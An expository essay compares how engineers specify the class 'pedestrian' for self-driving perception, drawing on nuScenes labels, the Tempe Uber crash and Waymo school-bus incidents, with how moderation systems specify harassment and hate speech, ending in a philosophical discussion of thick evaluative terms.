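The makers of benchmark datasets have drawn the boundary of "pedestrian" for more practical reasons. nuScenes is a collection of driving data from the United States and Singapore, with labels for 23 classes. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2020), in the supplement to *nuScenes*, explain that they reduced these to ten for the task of detecting objects, by merging similar classes and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. The classes that involve people came out as follows:

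| Class in the full collection | Class in the detection task |
|---|---|
| Adult | Pedestrian |
| Child | Pedestrian |
| Police officer | Pedestrian |
| Construction worker | Pedestrian |
| Wheelchair | None |
| Stroller | None |
| Personal mobility device | None |

Labellers for nuScenes draw one box around a wheelchair and the person in it, so the detection task, which excludes wheelchairs, also excludes the people using them. It likewise excludes children in strollers and people riding personal mobility devices, such as kick scooters. Missing these people does not lower a detector's benchmark scores. They appear to be excluded because the data contain too few examples, and Caesar and colleagues do not argue that wheelchair users are not pedestrians.

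Arizona's traffic code defines a pedestrian as any person afoot. It also counts people on self-balancing electric devices and people in wheelchairs, unless the wheelchair is a manual one that qualifies as a bicycle. This is a stipulated definition, one that an authority adopts for a purpose whether or not it matches ordinary use. Few people would describe a wheelchair user as "afoot", but lawmakers had to decide which road rules and protections would apply to wheelchair users.

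The nuScenes merger removes a legally important distinction between police officers and other pedestrians. An officer directing traffic is physically just another person on the road, but drivers must obey the officer's signals, and that authority is an institutional fact. Under the test that Mori and colleagues use, the officer and a passer-by would belong to different categories because a driver has different duties towards them. A car that relied only on the merged class could avoid hitting the officer but would have no basis for following the officer's signals.

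Under nuScenes rules, a construction worker is a pedestrian, which answers the practitioners' question for that benchmark only. Waymo and Cityscapes classify kick-scooter riders differently from each other, and the nuScenes detection task omits them.

### The Tempe crash

Convention can also enter a perception system through its predictions of what people will do. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

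The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then assigned her to several classes in turn, but never to "pedestrian":

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
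| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. It generally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving along the lane in the direction of traffic. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software also discarded its earlier positions. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would travel along a lane.

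At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than the design allowed. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such emergencies because it was worried about false alarms. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually. It was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the steering wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

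The NTSB named the inattention of the operator behind the wheel, not the misclassification, as the probable cause. She had been looking down at her phone, and would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its force if she had been watching the road. The NTSB also criticised Uber's management of safety risks, including the risk from software that could not correctly classify Herzberg or predict her path.

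### Whether the missing crosswalk affected the class or the path

Accounts of the crash disagree about how the absence of a crosswalk contributed to the software's errors. NBC Boston quoted an NTSB document saying that the software could classify an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. If so, the pedestrian class itself included a traffic norm, and a person crossing elsewhere could not belong to it. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, makes a narrower claim. It says that the software misclassified Herzberg and mispredicted her path because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the design made no provision for jaywalking pedestrians. The factual chapter of the final report repeats this explanation.

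In their analysis chapter, however, the investigators treated the two errors separately. They wrote that the software could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. They linked the wrong class to the general difficulty of identifying objects, which they described as a challenge for any automated driving system.

The design of the software supports this second account. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict from their observed speed that they would cross the road, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. This provision would have been useless if the class excluded everyone away from a crosswalk. The missing crosswalk therefore affected path prediction by design, but whether it also affected classification is unproven. The two errors made each other worse, because the software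 could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian.

Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the class changes and can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing between intersections. When the company replayed the sensor data through a newer version, the software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have braked early enough to prevent the crash. The replay does not show which change produced this result. Uber had also improved its detection of pedestrians and bicycles, according to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*.

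Uber already knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, and its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. A rule about where people may walk is weak evidence of where they will walk if people often break it.

The law gave Uber no reason to leave jaywalkers out of its pedestrian class. Arizona allows pedestrians to cross between neighbouring intersections with traffic signals only in a marked crosswalk, and the NTSB concluded that Herzberg's crossing violated state law. But the statute applies to pedestrians, so someone who violates it by crossing there is still a pedestrian. Arizona also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any roadway. Herzberg was on foot, so she was a pedestrian even though she was pushing a bicycle.

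### How jaywalking became an offence

Jaywalking is a much more recent category than walking across a street. According to the historian Peter Norton, pedestrians in American cities used the whole street until the early twentieth century. As cars became common, motoring organisations promoted the word "jaywalker" (a "jay" was an unsophisticated person from the country) to ridicule people who crossed wherever they liked. Cities then began to outlaw the practice, and the traffic ordinance that Los Angeles adopted in 1925 became a model for others.

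The offence still varies from place to place, so someone can cross two similar roads in the same way and commit an offence on only one of them. Pittsburgh City Paper noted that Pennsylvania, where Uber was also testing cars, does not confine pedestrians to crosswalks and intersections outside business districts, though they must yield to cars when they cross elsewhere. In California, a law that took effect in 2023 stops police from penalising people for jaywalking unless there is an immediate danger of a collision.

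"Jaywalker" is a socially constituted category, because nobody could be one without a norm about where to cross. It is still fairly easy to specify. A labeller who knows the local rules, the position of the crosswalks and the path someone took can usually tell whether that person was jaywalking, without judging how anyone felt about it.

### A school bus with its stop arm out

Some objects matter to drivers mainly because of the law. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends an arm with a stop sign. Like the line of stones in Searle's example, the arm keeps people back because they accept what it stands for, not because it physically blocks the road. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and remain stopped.

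On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. The account does not explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

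The mistake was about physical facts, although the signals have a legal meaning. Anyone with a clear view could have seen that the lights were flashing and the arms were out, and the bus had cameras that record such incidents. The assistant's answer resembles an ordinary labelling error, such as overlooking a pedestrian in a photograph.

Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop. The signals still meant the same thing, just as a norm stays the same when a labeller misapplies it. Developers who inferred the meaning of a stop arm from how people drove past this bus would have got it wrong.

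An earlier fault in Waymo's cars had a different cause. In December 2025 the company recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had driven on too soon after stopping, or starting to stop, for school buses. Waymo explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars were designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. After a change in how the software predicted other road users' intentions, it sometimes calculated that the car was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. The cars had apparently recognised the bus correctly but put the duty not to obstruct priority vehicles above the duty to stay stopped for the bus, so a better definition of the class "school bus" would not have corrected the fault.

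Waymo had updated all the affected cars by mid-November 2025, but reports of cars passing school buses continued. NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) explains that the regulator wants to know whether the software fix worked.

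The school bus cases also expose a gap in the tree of legal categories that Mori and colleagues built. They left out properties that can change over time, such as whether a light is flashing, and relations between objects. But a driver's duty towards a school bus depends on whether its signals are active, so a car that recognises every bus but cannot tell when they are active lacks the information it needs to obey the law.

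### What does not depend on convention

People who regard "pedestrian" as a physical class can accept all of these examples. They reply that convention sets the boundary of the class but does not determine whether a person is there. Once engineers or lawmakers have decided whether "pedestrian" includes wheelchair users, whether a pedestrian is on the road is a matter of fact.

In the Tempe crash, Herzberg would not have been jaywalking if Arizona had had no rules about crosswalks, but she would still have been on the road in front of the car. The software needed to register her presence whatever the rules were. To prevent collisions, developers might even drop the disputed boundary and have the car avoid any obstacle.

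This reply is convincing for people and other solid objects, but it does not cover everything a car has to recognise. A crosswalk exists because lawmakers have given a strip of road a special status. Paint usually marks the strip, but Arizona law also recognises unmarked crosswalks at intersections, where there may be no paint to detect. Engineers working on automated driving therefore have to specify some socially constituted categories alongside the physical ones.

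They can do so because traffic authorities want strangers to recognise these categories quickly, so they connect most of them to standard signs, lights and markings, or to simple rules about road layout. These cues can mislead, since a stop arm might jam open on an empty bus in a car park. But labellers who know the traffic code can usually work out an object's legal status from what they see. A category's dependence on convention is therefore not enough to explain why it is hard to specify.

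Harassment has no required public marking of this kind, and people who expect a penalty for abusive messages have a reason to disguise them. Many of the relevant norms are also unwritten and vary with the relationship between the people involved.

The two cases also differ in what is left if one ignores the norms. Without any traffic law, there would still be a person in the road and a reason to brake. In the harassment example, there would still be the forty messages to a former colleague, her request to stop and perhaps her distress. It is much less clear whether these are enough to identify the messages as harassment without a norm about who may contact whom.

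## How much of a class can be written as conditions and invariances

Engineers who cannot completely define a class can still write down some requirements that any correct classifier must meet. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, worked out how to do this for pedestrians. They were adapting ISO 26262, a road-vehicle safety standard that assumes developers can completely specify what each piece of software must do and then check the software against that specification.

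According to Salay and Czarnecki, developers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely and program it with radar, laser sensors and signal processing. They cannot do the same for "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", because it is unclear which conditions all pedestrians, and only pedestrians, meet. Salay and Czarnecki therefore want developers to program obstacle detection and keep machine learning for tasks like pedestrian detection. In their view, training examples do not make up for the missing specification, because there are only finitely many of them, whereas a single condition can cover every possible image of a certain kind.

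### Four forms of partial specification

A partial specification is a set of conditions that every correct classifier must satisfy but that do not fix its answer on every input. A complete specification leaves exactly one permissible answer for each input, and a partial one may leave several. For a classifier F that takes an input I, Salay and Czarnecki describe four forms:

- C is a sufficient condition if everything that meets it is in the class: I meets C ⇒ F(I) = yes.
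- C is a necessary condition if everything in the class meets it: F(I) = yes ⇒ I meets C.
- A change g is an invariant if it never alters the answer: F(g(I)) = F(I).
- A pair of changes (g, g′) is an equivariant if making change g to the input always makes change g′ to the output: F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)).

Their sufficient condition for a pedestrian is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and standing up. This isn't a necessary condition, since wheelchair users and people with one arm can also be pedestrians. Their necessary condition is being less than eight feet tall, which rules out lamp posts but not dogs. Moving a picture's contents one pixel to the right is an invariant because it shouldn't change the classifier's output. Their example of an equivariant is a program that lowers an image's resolution, since turning the input upside down also turns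 the output upside down. Similarly, if a street scene is mirrored, a detector that draws boxes around pedestrians should draw mirrored boxes.

Most of these have exceptions, and Salay and Czarnecki offer the two conditions only as highly likely to hold. A mannequin meets the sufficient condition, and a person on stilts can fail the necessary one. Invariance to a one-pixel shift also fails eventually, because enough shifts would push the pedestrian out of the picture. Engineers can handle such exceptions in physical terms, for example by requiring that the whole person stay in view or by treating figures in shop windows as possible mannequins.

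The conditions also have to be related to pixels. "Leg" and "torso" are no easier to specify than "pedestrian", a difficulty Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. One remedy is to describe the body as a jointed wire frame that a program can fit to an image. The method they cite for this still learns partly from examples, so even a simple condition on pedestrians does not remove the need for labelled data.

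### The same forms for harassment

One can write conditions and invariances for harassment in the same way. The table gives a plausible candidate for each form, along with a counterexample.

| Form | Candidate | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient condition | Contacting someone repeatedly after a request to stop | A detective keeps calling a reluctant witness |
| Necessary condition | Conduct on at least two occasions | A single post breaks a platform's rules |
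| Invariant | Rewording a message without changing its meaning | Someone rewrites an insult tactfully |
| Invariant | Changing the speaker | A member of the targeted group uses a slur about that group |
| Invariant | Changing the target | The same accusation concerns a neighbour, then a senator |
| Equivariant | Negating a message reverses its label | "We had lunch" stays harmless when negated |

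The two conditions come close to the law of England and Wales. Under the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997*, harassing a person includes alarming them or causing them distress, and conduct towards one person must take place on at least two occasions. The Act also exempts people who can show they were trying to prevent or detect crime, which is why the detective is a counterexample. Developers could add this exemption to the sufficient condition, much as they exclude mannequins from the pedestrian class. But the exemption depends on the sender's purpose, which a message seldom reveals reliably.

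The requirement of two occasions is precise, but a filter that judges messages one at a time cannot apply it. Outside that law, two occasions are not always necessary. Meta's *Bullying and harassment* policy protects private adults from targeted cursing if they report it themselves, and a single post can contain a targeted curse. A safer necessary condition is that harassment has a target, though a post that alludes to an old quarrel may not show who the target is.

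### Changing the words

Rewording a text is the closest equivalent to shifting an image by one pixel. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested how rewording affects six guard models, which are classifiers that screen language models' answers. They had a language model reword each answer, then used the same model to discard rewordings that changed the meaning. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41. Among answers that the guards had confidently rated unsafe, between 36% and 75%, depending on the guard, had at least one rewording that changed the label. For answers confidently rated safe, the figure was below 1%.

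A rewording can keep a sentence's meaning and still change its correct label, so these flips may not all be errors. Researchers on text detoxification collect rewordings meant to do both. For example, "your report is rubbish, you idiot" might become "your report has serious problems", which keeps the criticism and drops the abuse. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) describes a nine-language collection for which native speakers judged separately whether a rewritten sentence kept its meaning and which version was more toxic. In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024), English rewrites by people scored 0.820 for preserved meaning and 0.864 for changed style on automatic measures with a maximum of 1.

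Tone is part of what makes a message abusive, so an invariant for harassment can only cover rewordings that preserve tone as well as content. Pinneri and Louizos told their model to preserve both. The invariant then comes close to the empty claim that a label stays the same under any rewording that preserves whatever the label depends on. An invariant for a pedestrian detector avoids this problem, because an engineer can describe a one-pixel shift without mentioning pedestrians.

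Some changes of wording are less likely to change the label. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) describes a test suite for hate speech filters that amounts to a partial specification. The suite has 29 groups of short messages, and all the messages in a group have the same correct label. Hateful messages stay hateful when the writer swaps two letters, adds spaces or phrases the hatred as a question. Other small edits flip the label, such as changing "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants". Negation can make a message harmless, as in "No [group] deserves to die", or hateful, as in "[group] lives do not matter".

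Five trained labellers judged each message in the suite, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.93, which is close to perfect agreement. People can therefore specify and agree on a sizeable part of hate speech. The suite also exposed a fault in the Perspective API, which in 2020 scored 98.6% on explicit statements of hatred but only 3.8% on harmless statements that negated hatred.

Much of the high agreement comes from selection. Röttger and colleagues began with 59 candidate groups, drawn from earlier research and interviews with staff of organisations that deal with online hate, and kept only those with clear right answers. They left out humour because whether a joke is hateful depends heavily on value judgements. The suite also does not transfer intact to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) drops reclaimed slurs, which the targeted group has adopted for its own use, because most of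 its languages have no direct equivalent.

### Changing the speaker or the target

Who takes a photograph does not affect whether it shows a pedestrian, but whether a slur is harmful sometimes depends on who uses it, as *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) also notes.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested this with 21 members of groups targeted by three slurs. Each participant read 100 posts containing one of the slurs and said whether a moderation model should report each post as hate speech, first supposing its author belonged to the group and then supposing the author did not. For two of the three slurs, participants tended to want fewer posts reported when they supposed the author was a group member.

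The label is therefore not invariant to a change of speaker. It might still be equivariant if imagining an insider reliably turned "report" into "do not report", but the answers were too irregular. Annotators tended to treat posts they found derogatory alike whoever the author was, although the samples were too small for statistical significance. They also barely agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure related to kappa, where 0 is chance level) of 0.18 for imagined insiders and 0.15 for imagined outsiders.

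Changes of target are more predictable, because a platform can write rules for them. In the test suite by Röttger and colleagues, swapping one protected group for another leaves a plain statement of hatred hateful, but replacing the group with "cauliflower" makes it harmless. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) generally requires a toxicity classifier's output to stay the same after the first kind of swap, but notes exceptions such as changing "black power" to "white power", which is likely to make a harmless text toxic.

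For harassment, the target's status also matters. Under Meta's rules, public figures include state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with over a million followers and people who receive substantial news coverage. Private adults can have negative claims about their character removed by reporting them, a protection that adult public figures lack. The sentence "he is a hopeless liar" can therefore be permissible when it concerns a senator but break the rules when it concerns a neighbour, and its label can change without any edit once the neighbour reports it. A filter can apply these rules if it is given the target's identity and whether he has reported the sentence, but it can't determine either from the words alone.

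### How much change people tolerate

Most invariants need a limit. A little frost on a camera lens does not change what a driver can recognise, but thick frost hides the street. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set such limits by experiment. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, they require that it not affect the system's either.

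They studied eight changes to images: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, colour jitter, shifts in the red, green and blue values, image compression and random noise. To compare them, they measured visual change on a scale from 0 (no visible deterioration) to 1. About 2,000 participants saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. They then estimated how much visual change people could tolerate before their performance fell significantly.

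For frost they found two limits, 0.84 for giving correct answers and 0.91 for giving the same answers as before. Each limit belongs to a separate requirement:

- Correctness-preservation: on images with visual change up to 0.84, the system must be at least as accurate as on the original images.
- Prediction-preservation: on images with visual change up to 0.91, the system must keep its original answer at least as often as it does on images with hardly any change.

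Only the first requirement, preserving correctness, needs a ground truth. The second, preserving predictions, can be tested by comparing the system's answers with one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that was right about one of three original pictures and two of six brightened versions. Its accuracy was one third in both cases, so it preserved correctness. It did not preserve its predictions, because it changed its answer on one of the six brightened pictures but on none of the three that were only slightly brighter.

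None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, although several came close to preserving their predictions. The limits hold only for a particular task and kind of image. For example, both limits for frost fell to 0.61 on a collection of low-resolution images.

### What the two requirements would need for text

To test correctness-preservation for harassment, developers would need messages with labels that people accept as correct, and rewordings that should keep those labels. The test suite by Röttger and colleagues could supply some of these for hate speech. It has none for the jokes and other disputed cases that its makers left out, where there is no agreed correct label to preserve.

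Prediction-preservation avoids this problem, but an inaccurate classifier can still pass it. A detector that answers "no car" to every picture never changes its answer. Something similar happened when Pinneri and Louizos trained guards to score all rewordings of an answer alike. When they used the average of a guard's own scores as the target, its labels flipped much less often, partly because it had drifted towards calling everything safe. A more cautious target reduced the flips in all six guards and raised accuracy in five. Neither method trained on human labels, but Pinneri and Louizos needed a human-labelled benchmark to find out which had made the guards better.

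Both requirements also depend on people to show how much change is tolerable. Pinneri and Louizos left that judgement to a language model. A closer counterpart to the frost experiment would show some people a message and others a reworded version, to find out how much the wording can change before verdicts differ. Researchers could do this for harassment, but they would need more participants per message, because verdicts on the unaltered messages already vary, and they would have to give participants much more than a fifth of a second to read each one.

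They would also have to decide whose judgements count. Hu and colleagues could recruit participants through an online labour market because almost anyone who can see can recognise a car. Salay and Czarnecki likewise remark that someone inspecting a pedestrian detector can spot bad logic without a specification, because all humans are experts at recognising pedestrians. The low agreement that Chance and colleagues found suggests that reclaimed slurs have no comparable body of experts, even within the groups concerned. A limit on tolerable rewording would therefore reflect the judgements of the particular readers who took part.

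### A broader class in place of the disputed one

If a car only has to avoid collisions, the broader class "obstacle" can replace "pedestrian", and stopping for the wrong object often does little harm. Salay and Czarnecki point out that this substitution fails when the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, because it then has to identify the pedestrian. The broader class also loses information about how the object might move, as the Tempe crash showed.

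Braking too readily can also be dangerous. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) designed an emergency braking system for a driving simulator, which had to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian was imminent. They judged that braking for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone mistaken for a person, could be fatal. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but has no chance to counteract unwanted automatic braking. They therefore allowed the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres but limited false positives to 0.1% per image.

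Harassment is hard to replace with a broader class that is easier to specify. A word list could almost completely specify the class of messages that contain a slur, but a filter for that class would miss harassment that contains no slurs, such as forty polite messages to a former colleague.

The word list would also block a lot of legitimate speech. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight current systems on the 300 posts from the earlier study. A majority of annotators had judged the slur to be reclaimed in about 59% of those posts. One of the systems, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its makers designed it mainly for conversations with language models, but a platform that used it on such posts would silence the people whom rules against hate speech are meant to protect.

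Adding an exception to the policy helped only partly. When Chance and Chang told another system, ShieldGemma, that reclaimed language was not a violation, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also became more lenient toward derogatory posts, whose average score fell by 0.06.

A better candidate is any message that the recipient does not want. This class covers most direct harassment, and a recipient can apply it by blocking the sender, without anyone having to define harassment. It does not cover a campaign of posts about the recipient that other people read. If platforms also removed any post that its subject disliked, politicians could delete criticism of themselves. Meta uses the target's wishes in a more limited way, by requiring private adults to report some kinds of abuse themselves.

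According to its *LGBTQ+ safety policies* page, Meta allows people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way if their intention is clear, but may remove the content if it is not. Salay and Czarnecki propose a similar fallback for cars. If the detector identifies a pedestrian with low confidence, the car treats the object as a pedestrian if it is under eight feet tall. This may delay the car's passengers by a few seconds, whereas Meta's fallback can result in the removal of people's posts and mainly affects people whose intentions moderators find hard to read.

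A platform can make the broad class practical by responding less severely, for instance by sending doubtful messages to human moderators instead of deleting them. The moderators still have to decide which messages are harassment, whereas nobody has to decide whether an obstacle was a pedestrian once a car has stopped for it.

A narrower class is enough for some purposes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* estimates how common bullying and harassment are by counting only cases that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of context. This makes the estimate feasible, but it leaves out much of what makes harassment hard to specify.

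### Open texture

Even a careful definition can meet a case that nobody foresaw. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility open texture, and one of his examples was whether a cat that grew to a gigantic size would still be a cat. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point with a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. As *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) explains, Hart distinguished a settled core of meaning, which includes cars, from a penumbra of disputed cases. Bicycles, roller skates and prams raise doubts. *Speaking of Language* (2026) adds skateboards, and *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) adds ambulances.

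"Vehicle" and "pedestrian" are both physical words, but new inventions, such as powered leg braces that let people run at the speed of a bicycle, can make it unclear who counts as a pedestrian. Even "obstacle" is open-ended, since it is not obvious whether a drifting plastic bag, a cloud of steam or a pothole is one. Programmers can specify obstacles completely only by stipulating criteria such as a minimum size or degree of solidity, and an unforeseen object may show that they chose badly. Salay and Czarnecki's contrast between obstacles and pedestrians is therefore a matter of degree.

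People often decide unforeseen cases by considering the rule's purpose. An ambulance is a vehicle, but barring it from a park where someone is injured would not make the park safer. Language models seem able to reason this way too. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that a rule's wording and purpose both affected models' judgements of whether someone had broken it, much as they affect people's. *Speaking of Language* found more mixed results. Models' readings of legal terms correlated to some extent with human ones, but the models sometimes gave implausible answers when they had to choose between yes and no.

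Purpose gives less guidance when people disagree about how far a rule should reach. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared how five language models interpreted a set of rules without instructions on how to interpret them. The models mostly interpreted the rules broadly, including one about supporting life, liberty and personal security, but most of them interpreted a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. If developers give a model a rule about toxicity without saying how broadly to read it, part of the boundary depends on the model's interpretation.

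Courts narrow the penumbra by deciding cases, which later judges compare with new ones. Labelling teams can do the same. Waymo's decision to count kick-scooter riders as pedestrians settles the label for nearly every such rider, because the rider's clothes, the colour of the scooter and the weather don't affect it. A moderator's decision about one joke settles far fewer later cases, because the next joke may have a different speaker, target or tone, and any of these can change the label.

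## Whether a rule violation can be reduced to factual features

A platform that cannot define harassment outright might split the task. Labellers or classifiers would report features of each message, such as whether it contains a threat or obscene language, and a program would mark the message as a violation if any of the features is present. This plan can fail in two ways. Features such as "demeaning" may have no neutral description, so reporting them would already require the judgement the plan was meant to avoid. People may also report that a feature is present without concluding that anyone broke the rule. Philosophers have argued about neutral descriptions for decades, and more recently researchers have tested the step from features to verdicts by experiment.

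### Thick terms and shapelessness

A thick term both describes and evaluates. Calling a man cruel condemns him and indicates roughly what he did, whereas calling him bad only condemns him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) also counts kind, courageous, tactful, selfish and boorish as thick. Moderation policies contain many such terms, including abusive, demeaning and insulting.

The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that the things a thick term covers may share no feature that can be described in neutral words. He accepted that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some non-evaluative way. If two messages have exactly the same wording, senders, recipients and history, either both are cruel or neither is. But cruel acts may still have no neutral feature common to all of them. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes a passage in which McDowell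 says that however long a list of cases one gives in neutral terms, there may be no way to group just those cases together using those terms. A person may have to understand the evaluation to extend the list correctly to new cases. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of the evaluative.

Väyrynen collects examples from other philosophers. Margaret Little observes that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while the pain of a spinal tap is not. Simon Kirchin describes an adult who refuses chocolate to a child who badly wants it. The refusal might be cruel, but it can be kind if the adult is worried about the child's teeth, and sharing the chocolate might be kinder still if somebody has just hurt the child's feelings. Kirchin thinks such variations could go on indefinitely.

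Shapelessness can be a claim about meaning or about the things themselves. The weaker claim is that no neutral description is part of what "cruel" means. The stronger claim is that no neutral description fits all and only the cruel acts, even one that people might discover after long inquiry. The weaker claim need not be a problem for a platform, which needs criteria that work, whether or not they give the meaning of a word. Chemists, for example, found a reliable test for water that is not part of the meaning of "water".

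The stronger claim would matter a great deal, but Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature. McDowell was only trying to remove a prejudice against it, and the strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone openly defend is that the claim may be true for all we know.

### The argument from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that a descriptive pattern must exist. They pointed out that descriptive information readily changes moral verdicts. We may think an action wrong because it broke a promise, then right because breaking it saved a life, then wrong again because many more people died as a result.

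Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument starts from the fact that people learn a word from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. Since nobody could have learned all the cases one by one, Jackson, Pettit and Smith infer that people must have picked up something the cases have in common. Tsu (2012) sets out and criticises this argument in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*.

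The common element can be a disjunction, meaning a list of alternatives joined by "or". Ludwig Wittgenstein held that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. If some games involve scoring, others involve luck and others involve pretending, they all fit the pattern "scoring or luck or pretending". Unlike a list of known games, this pattern could also cover a game not yet invented. Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow that the pattern for a moral term may be enormously complex.

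Jonathan Dancy denies that learning requires this kind of pattern. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), he accepts that the challenge needs an answer but argues that we can't infer shared similarities from the fact that a concept can be learned. According to Tsu, Dancy relies on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people learn many concepts from features of typical members. Her subjects identified robins as birds faster than they identified penguins, which would be odd if they were checking both for a feature that all birds share.

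Rosch's results are evidence against a single feature shared by every member of a category, but the members could still follow a looser pattern. A program that can measure how closely an act resembles typical cruel acts has a descriptive test for cruelty, although the test has no sharp boundary. McDowell's supporters would answer that the evaluation determines which resemblances matter. Tsu gives the example of an adult son who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents, which a Chinese observer would recognise as filial piety. An outsider could watch several such performances, notice what they have in common and still not see why they are pious. However, the outsider might still learn to predict which acts the locals call pious, which is all a classifier has to do.

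Jay Garfield raised a different objection, that people with limited minds could learn only a short, clear pattern, yet nobody has managed to state one even for "game". But people can learn things they cannot state. Most of us can recognise a friend's face but cannot describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. Tsu replies that Jackson, Pettit and Smith must then explain how people learn such a complicated pattern.

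Tsu also mentions jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemical composition. He regards "jadeite or nephrite" as too trivial to count as a shared shape, but it would work very well for specifying a classifier. The philosophical dispute is partly about what deserves to be called a pattern, and engineers can use a much weaker standard.

Väyrynen's answer is the most relevant to the comparison between harassment and pedestrians. He grants that we may be unable to say what cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty, but doubts that this has anything to do with the concept being evaluative. Philosophers have struggled to define "horse" and "red" in independent terms, and "painful" may also be impossible to define without relying on the idea of pain. Some biological terms for body structures are similarly hard to define, because a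 structure can keep its role in development even when the underlying genes or molecules change. If Väyrynen is right, shapelessness does not distinguish harm categories from categories like "pedestrian", for which engineers cannot state necessary and sufficient conditions either.

A labeller from almost anywhere can learn to pick out horses from a few pictures without a definition, but learning to pick out demeaning remarks without one may take long familiarity with the people who make and receive them.

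### What each side implies for definitions and classifiers

If the stronger shapelessness claim is true, any definition of harassment written in neutral words will misclassify some new cases, however many clauses its writers add. The writers would have to keep words like "demeaning" and find labellers who understand the evaluation those words express. The labellers would not need to agree with that evaluation, just as an anthropologist can learn to recognise what a community finds shameful without finding it shameful herself.

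If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a neutral definition is possible in principle but may be far too long for anyone to write or use. For now, their supporters and McDowell's would therefore write much the same document, with some thick words, many examples and rules for hard cases. But the first group would think added clauses can bring the definition steadily closer to the right boundary, while McDowell's supporters would expect surprising cases to keep appearing.

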